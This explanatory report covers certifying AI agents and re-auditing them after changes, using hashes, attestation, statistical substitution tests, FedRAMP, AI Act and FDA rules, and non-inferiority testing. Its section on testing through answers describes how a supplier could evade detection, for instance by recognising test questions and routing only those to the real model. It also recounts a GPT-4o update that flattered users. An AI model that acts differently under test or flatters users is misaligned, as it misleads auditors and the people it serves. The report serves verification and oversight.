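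The software found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates (5%) and 274 archived ones (7%). These figures are probably too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. About half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, because products often enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in them.

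Of the vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the certification date, so a buyer who relies on the original documents will miss most of the flaws now known. This doesn't show that the laboratories did poor work, because no evaluation can list flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The other 41% were public before certification, but some of the products may already have contained the fix. The matching was also fairly coarse and could link version 5.1.2 of a product to a flaw recorded for version 5.1.

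Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. Products evaluated at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws, but about as many of them. The correlation between a product's level and the average severity of its flaws was −0.28, while the correlation with their number was −0.02. The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it cannot show how much security certification adds.

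The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become known since certification. One update kept the vulnerable feature and changed the instructions so that it would stay switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several dismissed flaws as outside the target of evaluation and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. Buyers therefore cannot assume from a recent maintenance date that the vendor has fixed every known flaw.

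Shared components made flaws harder to trace. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in an Infineon software library that let attackers work out private encryption keys. A warning sent to EU governments that June named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. It did not alert Estonia, whose national identity cards used a different chip with the same library. Software from the *sec-certs* study linked the flaw to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to them. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on a single Infineon chip with the flawed library. If a weakness were found in a popular AI model, certificates that named the model and its version would let buyers find the affected agents in the same way.

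The collection has grown since the study. Ukrop (2025) counted 6,446 Common Criteria certificates, and the project's website, sec-certs, processes new ones every week. In the November 2026 interview, Bakhtina still cited the 2024 figure for vulnerabilities disclosed after certification, roughly six in ten.

### What identifies a version of an AI system

An AI certificate that gives only a product name and version number relies on the provider to change the number whenever anything important changes. A stricter certificate would list the parts of the system that affect its behaviour.

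| Part | What to record | A change that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The exact files and their numerical precision | The company running the model compresses it to save money |
| System prompt | The full text | Norvale adds two sentences about a summer sale |
| Filters | Version, rules and thresholds | Norvale loosens a filter after customers complain |
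| Retrieval data (documents the agent looks up) | A dated copy, or the source and access rules if the data is live | Kestrel Home rewrites its returns policy |
| Tools | Code, permissions and limits | Norvale raises the refund limit to €500 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other limits on word choice, and reasoning effort | A supplier changes a default |
| Upstream model behind an API | Supplier and dated model version | A supplier points the same name at a newer model |

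A model chooses its words partly at random, to a degree set by its temperature, so an agent can pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even if the system hasn't changed. The auditor should therefore record how many times each test ran and how often the agent passed. If Relay refuses an improper refund in 98 of 100 attempts, a later failure might reflect the 2% failure rate already measured rather than a change by Norvale.

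Some parts of a certified system cannot stay fixed. Kestrel Home's order records change every few minutes, and an agent working from January's orders would be useless. For data like this, the certificate can only specify where the data comes from and what the agent may do with it. An attacker who can write into those records, perhaps through the delivery notes, could still influence the certified version.

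The upstream model is the hardest part to pin, because Norvale does not control it. Norvale can ask for a dated version, but it cannot inspect the weights or the computers that run them, or stop the supplier from retiring that version. When the supplier withdraws Relay's model in April, Norvale cannot keep the certified agent running, even if it makes no changes of its own. A strictly pinned certificate would then describe a system that no longer exists, with more than nine months left before the certificate expires. A provider seeking a twelve-month certificate should check beforehand that its supplier will keep the model available for that long.

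### Checking the files and the computers

Suppose Kestrel Home wants to know in March whether the agent on its website is the one the auditor tested. The usual way to check whether a file has changed is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code. In January the auditor could calculate hashes for Relay's prompt, filter rules and tool code and print them on the certificate. A hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so Norvale could keep its prompt secret.

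A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but Kestrel Home has no access to Norvale's servers. If Norvale emails the right hashes, the shop still has to trust that the live agent uses those files. Any edit to the prompt also changes the hash, whether it corrects a typing error or removes the rule against improper refunds, so somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

Hardware attestation can provide evidence about the live system. A security chip or a protected area of the processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hashes with a key the operator cannot extract. Kestrel Home, or a service working for it, checks the signature and compares the hashes with those on the certificate. It should also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in its reply, so that Norvale cannot reuse an old report. The connection to the agent also has to end inside the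 attested system, because otherwise Norvale could run the certified version on one computer and answer customers from another.

Attestation works only if every company whose computers run part of the system takes part. Norvale can attest to its own server, but the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier would have to use suitable hardware and let the auditor record the correct hashes. The security chip used for attestation may also be flawed. TPM-Fail, one of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues examined, let attackers recover private keys from a certified chip of this kind. With such a key, an attacker could sign a false report about what a computer is running.

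### Testing the model through its answers

If the supplier offers no attestation, a buyer can send questions to the model and analyse the answers statistically. Much of the research on this method concerns dishonest suppliers that charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how a supplier might avoid detection. The supplier could compress the advertised model, mix its answers with those of a substitute, limit the information it returns, or recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. A buyer can make test questions harder to recognise by writing them to resemble ordinary customer messages.

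*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a test that uses the text of the answers to detect when a different model is responding. When a different model handled every request, IRIS raised an alarm 78% of the time. It also estimated that the substitute had handled only 53% of the requests.

| What had changed | How often IRIS raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Different base model | 78% |
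| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature set to zero | 60% |
| Same model, reasoning effort changed between lowest and highest | 61% |

The test ignores small changes in temperature, which is useful for detecting fraud because the customer still gets the model it paid for, but is a weakness for checking a pinned certificate because the temperature is part of the certified configuration. A positive result also doesn't identify what changed, because a large change in reasoning effort triggered the test almost as often as a different model did.

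False alarms become a problem when the supplier rarely replaces the model. If the supplier had replaced the model in 2 of 100 checks and slightly changed the temperature in the other 98, then at the reported rates the test would catch one or two of the replacements and raise about eight alarms over temperature. Roughly five out of six alarms would not involve a new model. An alarm would therefore give Kestrel Home reason to ask questions or run more tests, but not to accuse the supplier of fraud.

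A supplier can also replace the model for only some requests. If it sends 5% of requests at random to a cheaper model, there is a 36% chance that 20 test questions will all reach the original model. With 100 questions, about five answers should come from the cheaper model, but the buyer still has to identify them among the other 95. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats these small shares as the hard and commercially important case, because the supplier saves money while most answers stay the same.

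*API-TAIL* uses a different method, in which the auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how likely that copy is to produce each answer. Honest suppliers also vary their temperature, default prompts and software, often without documenting it, so an auditor who compares the answers with a single reference setup can mistake an ordinary configuration choice for a substitution. The method requires the model's weights, so buyers of closed models can't use it unless the supplier cooperates or a trusted auditor holds a copy.

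Kestrel Home can check even less, because it sees the model only through Relay, with Norvale's prompt and filter in between. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses similar conditions, in which users cannot control the prompts or sampling or see internal records. According to the paper, tests based only on behaviour or writing style often fail against realistic substitutions. Its method instead examines the reasoning summaries that some models provide, but a customer-service agent might not show these to its users.

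Direct tests work better for the other parts of the agent. To check the refund limit, Kestrel Home can set up a test order and ask Relay to refund €101. For the model, Kestrel Home would do better to require Norvale to pass on the supplier's dated version name and any attestation, and to use statistical tests as an occasional cross-check.

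## Deciding which changes require a new assessment

Once a change to a system comes to light, a certification scheme can do nothing, require the provider to give notice, reassess the affected parts, or require a new certificate. Requiring too much leads providers to put off useful updates, while requiring too little leaves the certificate attached to a system that nobody has examined. FedRAMP, the AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sort changes differently, but all three leave much of the sorting to the provider.

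### FedRAMP's four categories

Cloud providers with US government customers used to need permission for significant changes to their services. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), this requirement was historically one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of cloud products. In February 2026 FedRAMP began letting all providers notify their customers instead of asking for approval. The notification process becomes compulsory along with the rest of the 2026 rules, but Rev5 services have a grace period until June 2027.

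FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the procedure as a series of questions. The provider first asks whether the change is significant. If it is, the provider asks whether it would move the service to a different certification class, then whether it is routine and recurring, and then whether it is transformative. Any significant change that fits none of these descriptions is adaptive, and FedRAMP expects most irregular changes to be of this kind.

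| Type of change | Example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Installing ordinary software patches | Keep a record of the decision; FedRAMP advises against sending a formal notice |
| Adaptive | Releasing a feature that took several weeks to develop | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving to a different infrastructure supplier | Give notice of initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and of final plans at least 10 business days before; report within 5 business days after finishing, and again within 5 after verification |
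| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP has no separate category for partial reassessment, but a transformative change can lead to a partial reassessment. The provider has to report any new risks and attach the security assessment report if there is one. It SHOULD also have an outside assessor review the plan beforehand where a security decision needs human judgement. Since this review is not a MUST, the change can go ahead without it. Customers still get six weeks' warning to ask questions or make other arrangements.

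Adding a model to an already approved AI service can count as adaptive if the change does not expose federal customer data to a new service. An AI feature that affects the data in a new way, for example by sending it to another company or using it for training, counts as transformative. If Relay came under these rules, moving to the same supplier's next model in April would probably be adaptive, and Kestrel Home might hear about it two weeks later. Switching to a rival supplier would probably be transformative because customers' messages would go to a new company.

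This distinction suits a programme that certifies data security, but it is less useful to a shop that wants to know how its agent treats customers. A successor model that invents returns policies would fall into the same category as one that doesn't, because both send data to the same place.

In an emergency, a provider may make any significant change, including a transformative one, before giving notice. Afterwards it must notify everyone concerned, supply the usual documents and complete an appropriate assessment. Norvale could therefore block the photograph attack the day it learned of it and keep Relay certified. Even without the exception, the repair might count as routine, since that category includes updates to security signatures and ordinary fixes.

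### The AI Act's test

The AI Act has a simpler rule for high-risk systems already on the market, which need a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces, defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

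A provider can therefore start by checking whether it planned for the change in the initial assessment. If it did, the change is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the system needs a new assessment under Article 43(4) if the change affects compliance, for example by altering accuracy or weakening human oversight, or if it gives the system a new purpose.

Recital 128, part of the Act's introductory text, sets a lower threshold than the article. As reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 128* (2024), it calls for a new assessment after a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The article requires one only when the change actually affects compliance. The difference matters when a provider has replaced a model but not yet tested it. Under the recital's wording, the provider needs a new assessment straight away, but under the article's it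 might run its own tests first and find that nothing relevant has changed. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release also do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the system has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because learning beyond them could create new risks.

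For a new conformity assessment, the European Commission's Blue Guide, a general guide to EU product law, lets a provider reuse tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. A substantial modification can therefore lead to a partial re-examination, followed by a new certificate where the Act requires one.

The test also matters for older systems. According to the European Commission, most high-risk systems already in use when the Act's rules take effect fall under the Act only if somebody significantly modifies them. Their providers therefore have an extra reason to keep changes small, or to describe them as small.

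Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date. The Commission does not appear to have published them by late November 2026. In June CERRE still described them as forthcoming, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on a different document, a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk in the first place.

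Meanwhile, providers can borrow from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a cybersecurity law that defines substantial modification in almost the same way. The Commission's draft guidance on that law asks whether a software update introduces new threats, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since published the guidance in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The draft's questions would work well for Relay's refund tool, but they would not show whether a recruitment system had become less fair to older applicants.

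### Five changes to a recruitment system

CERRE applies the AI Act's test for substantial modification to the case of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The vendor's conformity assessment covered entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless they were anticipated in the initial assessment.

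It then describes four smaller changes but does not classify them, so the answers in the last four rows of the table are what the wording of the test suggests.

| Change | What it might affect | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions, new staff data and video analysis | Purpose, performance and risks | Probably, unless planned |
| Use for every vacancy at the company | The range of people affected | Unclear, because the purpose has grown within one listed use |
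| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Results for different demographic groups | No, if the vendor planned the retraining and set limits; otherwise it depends on the shift |
| New scoring weights and a lower shortlist cut-off | Who reaches the shortlist | Probably not, if the assessment covered that range of settings |
| A newer general-purpose model beneath the system | Accuracy, by a significant amount | Probably, unless planned |

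The second row depends on how one reads "intended purpose". Shortlisting regional managers goes beyond entry-level retail jobs, but both uses count as recruitment under the Act. A system tested on applications for shop work may also rank managers poorly, because their applications list different kinds of experience. CERRE asks the Commission to say how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before the change becomes substantial.

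The retailer can change the scoring weights on the vendor's settings screen, without new code or training data. Under the Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the vendor tested only the default settings, an HR manager could in theory make the retailer take on those duties by changing the weights. A vendor can reduce this risk by testing all the settings it lets customers use and locking the rest. The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change.

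The vendor swapped the model itself, so it remains the provider. The exemption for learning systems is a poor fit, because the recital describes systems that adapt automatically and here the vendor deliberately installed a different model. The vendor's better argument is that it planned for the swap in its initial assessment. Without such a plan, the swap is probably a substantial modification if it significantly affects accuracy, and may be one even if accuracy improves. The definition refers to changes that affect compliance, not only those that damage it, and a system that is more accurate overall can be less accurate for a particular group.

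It is unclear how much planning is enough. A vendor could write that it "will update the underlying model from time to time", and so foresee the update without assessing any of its effects. CERRE points out that providers can strategically choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, since a broad one leaves fewer changes to reassess later. The FDA specifies in more detail than the EU what such a plan should contain.

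### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes an authorised medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority over such plans for all types of device.

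FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI and asks for three things:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that a table should link each modification to the tests that apply to it, and that the manufacturer should consider the modifications both individually and in combination. Users should learn about the plan from the labelling and public summaries.

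The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining a model on new data to make it more accurate, or extending it to images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that detects lung disease into software that detects cancer.

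Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its manufacturer updated the diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to reach the same targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). The developers kept patients in the test data separate from those in the training data. Before release, they also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

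Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use a plan from 2023 to 2025, which they called a "missed opportunity". The counts do not explain the low uptake. Some manufacturers may expect few changes, while others may find it harder to specify an update in advance than to apply again when they need it.

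There is less evidence on how well the plans work. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, an early report on the programme, found that it was hard to tell whether it was delivering the faster reviews that manufacturers wanted. Showing that the updated devices were safe would require comparing devices updated under a plan with devices that went through a fresh review, because the speed of a review does not measure safety. Outsiders also have little data, because only 77 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported patients' sex, race or ethnicity. Without this information in the original summary, a hospital cannot easily tell whether an update has made the device worse for some of its patients.

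### When providers classify their own changes

A provider that classifies its own changes saves time and money by choosing the lighter category. Under FedRAMP's rules, a provider that calls a change transformative must wait six weeks before starting. If it calls the same change adaptive, it can start at once and give notice later, and if it calls the change routine, its customers may never hear about it. Providers have a stronger incentive to choose the lighter category under the AI Act, because it lets them avoid a new assessment entirely. Some providers, such as vendors of recruitment software, also assess their own systems, so neither the classification nor the assessment has to involve an outsider.

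Critics have raised a similar objection to the Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. An open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026 complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

FedRAMP's experience shows why a scheme might accept the risk of letting providers classify their own changes. When providers had to ask permission, some found it easier to maintain a separate product for the government, and agencies could wait longer for improvements. An outside body would also have to understand each change well enough to classify it, and a provider that releases weekly would need about 50 decisions a year.

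FedRAMP requires providers to document their decisions so that they can be checked. Each notice of a change must explain why the provider chose that category, include its impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. The provider must also keep records of how it classified every potentially significant change and give them to FedRAMP on request. As part of a formal corrective action plan, FedRAMP can require a provider to delay changes or get approval in advance.

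These safeguards are weakest for changes that a provider calls routine, because no notice goes out and nobody outside has a reason to ask for the records. An assessor could check a random sample of these changes. Suppose a provider labelled 200 changes routine in a year and should have sent a notice for 10 of them. A sample of 20 would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10. If the provider had mislabelled only one change, the chance would fall to 10%. Sampling can therefore detect frequent mislabelling but will usually miss a single serious case, so an assessor should check every change to the model, the tools or the permissions and sample the rest.

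### Small updates with large effects

Even an honest provider can misjudge a change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's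 release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

A provider following FedRAMP's categories might well have honestly called a similar update adaptive or routine, since it added no new service and sent no data anywhere new. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system might have concluded just as honestly from its test results that the update did not affect compliance.

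One remedy is to classify a change by its measured effects instead of by the size of the edit or the developer's expectations. CERRE suggests asking whether a change adds functions that create new risks, or significantly alters performance, bias or robustness. It also suggests looking at the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the people responsible for oversight. Raising Relay's refund limit to €500 would then stand out, even if the edit was small.

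However, measured effects are only as informative as the tests, and OpenAI's tests did not measure the trait that caused the trouble. A scheme can allow for this by requiring a retest for some changes, whatever the provider expects. For any new model or retrained version, it could require at least a notice and a repeat of the original tests, including those for behaviour the developer did not mean to change. It could also require a gradual release and a way to restore the previous version. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it still had it. Norvale could not do the same once its supplier withdraws the old model in April, so it would need to test the successor while both are still available.

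This would cost more than trusting the provider's judgement, and most retests would find nothing wrong. CERRE warns that if too many updates count as substantial, providers may stop improving their systems. Its research series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower reading of the term. The concern is still reasonable. A notice and an automated retest cost far less than a new certificate, so a scheme with those intermediate steps can be more cautious than one that offers only a full assessment or nothing.

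### How broad an advance plan can be

A change control plan can be so broad that it covers almost anything. If Norvale's plan allowed "model updates that maintain or improve performance", Norvale could change all of Relay's behaviour under the same certificate. The auditor would have tested one agent in January and, in effect, approved others that did not yet exist. The same problem arises under the AI Act if a vendor can avoid reassessment just by predicting that it will change its model.

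Under the FDA's approach, an assessor can reject the plan itself. A usable plan for Relay might allow Norvale to move to a newer dated model from the same supplier if the refund limit stays at €100 and the new version passes all of January's tests. Moving to another supplier or adding a third tool would fall outside the plan and require a reassessment.

The pass mark has to allow for random variation. Suppose Relay refuses improper refunds 98% of the time, and the plan requires at least 98 refusals in 100 attempts. Relay would fail that test about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. A worse model that refused only 95% of the time would still pass about one time in eight, and Norvale could repeat the test until the model passed. With 1,000 attempts and a limit of 30 improper refunds, the unchanged Relay would pass about 99% of the time and the worse model almost never. The plan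 should therefore fix the number of attempts and require Norvale to report every run of the test.

It should also specify what each new version is compared with. If each version may be up to two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could take Relay from 98% to 88% without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's plan prevents this for overall accuracy by requiring every version to meet the original targets. But for groups of patients, it compares each version with the previous one, so small declines could in principle add up.

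CERRE proposes a periodic check on whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. The check would also need to cover more than the updated product, since a planned update to one hospital system can disrupt others that rely on its output.

Advance plans work best when someone independent reviews them. The FDA does this for medical devices, and a certification body could do it for Relay. Under the AI Act, a vendor of recruitment software usually writes and assesses its own plan, so a vague plan may go unchallenged until a national authority investigates. The Commission could reduce this risk by specifying in its guidelines that a change counts as planned only if the initial assessment describes it, sets a test for it and states what result would rule it out.

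## Delta audits that reassess only what has changed

A delta audit examines only what has changed since a system was certified and relies on the earlier audit for the rest. The change can be in the system, as when Norvale replaces the model inside Relay, or in the standard, as when a new edition adds a requirement. Common Criteria's assurance continuity procedure is a long-established example. The method works only if the auditor can tell which earlier results still hold, which is often difficult with AI systems.

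### Auditing a new version of Relay

In April Norvale prepares Relay 5.0, which replaces the withdrawn model with its successor. The auditor first lists every difference from Relay 4.2 in the model, prompt, filter, tools, data sources and settings. Norvale mentions only the new model in its release notes, but the prompt's hash has also changed because somebody shortened the prompt, so the auditor adds it to the list.

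Next, the auditor works out which claims behind the certificate depend on the changed parts, and what evidence supported those claims.

| Claim behind the certificate | Evidence from January | What the auditor does for Relay 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds €100 | Tests of the refund tool's code | Confirms that the code is the same and keeps the result |
| Relay refuses at least 97% of improper refund requests | Simulated conversations | Repeats the tests |
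| Relay does not invent returns policies | Simulated conversations | Repeats the tests |
| The filter blocks personal data | Tests of the filter on the old model's answers | Repeats the tests on the new model's answers |
| Norvale can respond to a security breach | A written plan and interviews | Keeps the result |

An auditor could easily miss the fourth row, because Norvale did not change the filter. But January's tests showed only that the filter caught personal data in the formats the old model used. If the new model spells out phone numbers in words, the same filter may let them through.

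The auditor then repeats the tests for the affected claims and a sample of the tests for the others. For example, it might request a few refunds of €101 even though the refund code hasn't changed. The sample mainly checks whether the auditor correctly traced which claims the change affects. If one of the sampled tests fails, the auditor has missed a dependency and should reconsider every claim it had set aside.

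Finally, the certification body issues a supplement to the certificate. The supplement should name Relay 5.0, list which claims rest on April tests and which still rest on January tests, and leave the expiry date at 1 February 2027. Without those dates, Kestrel Home could mistake the supplement for the result of a full new audit.

### Auditing Relay against a new edition

In July, edition 2026-3 of the agent standard starts to require human approval for refunds above €50. The auditor now compares two editions of the standard instead of two versions of the software. If it last assessed Relay against 2026-1, it has to compare 2026-3 with that edition, because a comparison with 2026-2 would miss the April changes. It also has to match requirements by content, because a new edition may merge or renumber them, as happened to AIUC-1's requirement on documenting approvals.

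A reworded requirement may need no new evidence. But if the new edition raises the number of test attempts from 100 to 1,000, the auditor has to run more tests even though Relay hasn't changed. The approval requirement requires more work still, because Norvale has to build something before the auditor can test it.

Once Norvale adds the approval step, it has a new version of Relay, so the auditor also has to trace the effects of that change. Relay might now promise a customer a refund that staff later refuse, which would affect the claim that Relay gives customers accurate information. The auditor would test refunds just below and just above €50, and also try to obtain €90 as two refunds of €45. It would then sample the unaffected requirements and issue a supplement that names the new edition.

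### Recording what each claim depends on

Tracing is easier if the provider has written down why each claim should be true. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case: claims, which are true-or-false statements; evidence, such as test results, which establishes facts; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

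The claim about Relay's refund limit is that no single refund exceeds €100. The evidence is a test of the refund tool. The argument is that the tool's code rejects larger amounts and that Relay has no other way to pay a customer. If Norvale later adds a tool that issues vouchers, the refund tool's code and test results stay the same, but the argument fails. An auditor who had only a list of test results would have no reason to reopen the claim.

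Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, and a registry that keeps the approved versions. An auditor could then look up a changed part and find every claim that depends on it.

Reassessing only what has changed works well for conventional machinery, where engineers build each component to a specification and the same input produces the same output. A language model's abilities come from training, and developers discover many of them only afterwards. The same weights help produce every answer, so an auditor cannot identify the weights that produce answers about refunds and reassess only those. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier's update can make the safety case outdated even if the provider changes nothing.

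Changing the model can have drastic effects. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tests scientific hypotheses. When researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the share of false hypotheses it accepted on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%. An upgrade to a better model would usually do less harm, but nobody could have predicted the size of this effect from a list of changed parts. After a change of weights, the auditor should therefore treat every claim about the model's behaviour as affected.

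Tracing still saves work on claims that rest on ordinary code or on the organisation, and providers can design the system so that more claims do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which is about machines such as self-driving cars, recommends a written contract for each AI component, stating what the component assumes about its inputs and what its outputs should satisfy. Relay could let the model request a refund only by supplying an order number, an amount and a reason, which ordinary code then checks. That code would reject an invalid request from any model but, like a certified core, would not cover what Relay tells customers about returns.

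### Showing that a new version is no worse

For the claims that need new tests, the auditor has to decide whether Relay 5.0 performs about as well as Relay 4.2. The two versions will rarely fail exactly the same number of tests, so the scheme first sets a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate that it will tolerate. The auditor starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and passes it only if the results make that assumption implausible. This is a non-inferiority test. The new version passes if

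d + 1.645 × SE < M

where d is the new version's observed failure rate minus the old version's, and M is the margin. SE is the standard error, which measures how far d is likely to differ from the true difference by chance. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin to about 5%. If each version faces n independent test cases and their failure rates are p₁ and p₂, then

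SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The auditor also needs enough cases to give a good version a fair chance. To give a version that is exactly as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing (the test's power), each version needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / M²

Suppose both versions wrongly grant 2% of improper refund requests, and the margin is one percentage point. Each version then needs n = 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 2,400 cases. If Relay 4.2 failed 48 of its 2,400 cases, Relay 5.0 could fail at most 55 and still pass.

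Many audits would be too small for this. If each version failed six of 300 cases, the new version could still plausibly be 1.9 percentage points worse. That exceeds the one-point margin, so it would not pass despite the identical results. Halving the margin to half a point would raise the requirement to about 9,700 cases per version. The right margin depends on how much harm an extra failure does, so statistics cannot determine it.

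An auditor can avoid these numbers by asking the easier question of whether the tests found a significant decline, but almost any update will pass if the test is small enough. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which a new version is worse by 0.20 on a quality measure, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. A rule that blocks only updates with detected harm would release this version about 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

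The difference matters even more when the auditor checks several groups of users separately. A common statistical correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence in each one. This makes it harder for an update to pass under the non-inferiority rule but easier under the other rule, where harm becomes harder to detect.

The test cases also have to be independent. A model that mishandles one wording of a scenario will probably mishandle others, so 50 scenarios with 48 rewordings each don't amount to 2,400 independent tests. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that trains on tasks it proposes itself, counts each family of related tasks only once when testing whether an update improves the model.

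Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the work. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses this paired comparison to measure a change in accuracy. If both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, that prompt doesn't affect the measured difference, so nobody has to judge whether the answer was right. If half of Relay's failures occur on the same cases in both versions, about 1,240 shared cases would be enough, instead of 2,400 for each version. The comparison works best for clear outcomes, such as granting or refusing a refund, because two models rarely word a whole reply identically.

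Even 2,400 cases provide little evidence about rare disasters. If Relay never revealed another customer's address in that many attempts, the true rate could still be as high as one in 800. For such failures, the auditor has to rely more on attacks designed to cause them and on limits enforced by ordinary code.

### How small losses add up

Small declines can add up over a series of delta audits, just as they can under a loose change control plan. Suppose the scheme allows each version's failure rate to be up to half a percentage point higher than the previous version's, and the tests are large enough to measure this accurately. If each of ten updates adds the full half point, Relay's failure rate rises from 2% to 7%, even though the auditors correctly find each increase within the limit.

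Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They allowed sensitivity or specificity to fall by up to five percentage points if the other measure improved. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so every two updates left the software 1.25 points worse on both. This decline regularly occurred under a policy that compared each update with the last approved version.

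The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, like the original accuracy targets in Fibresolve's plan. For Relay, the baseline could be the version assessed in the full audit. If Relay's failure rate may never be more than half a percentage point above its January level, it cannot exceed 2.5%, however many updates Norvale makes.

But a fixed baseline does not protect later improvements. If an update in May cut Relay's failures to 1%, an update in June could bring them back to 2.5% and still pass. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing updates with the original version performed almost as badly as approving everything, while comparing them with the latest version gave the best average performance.

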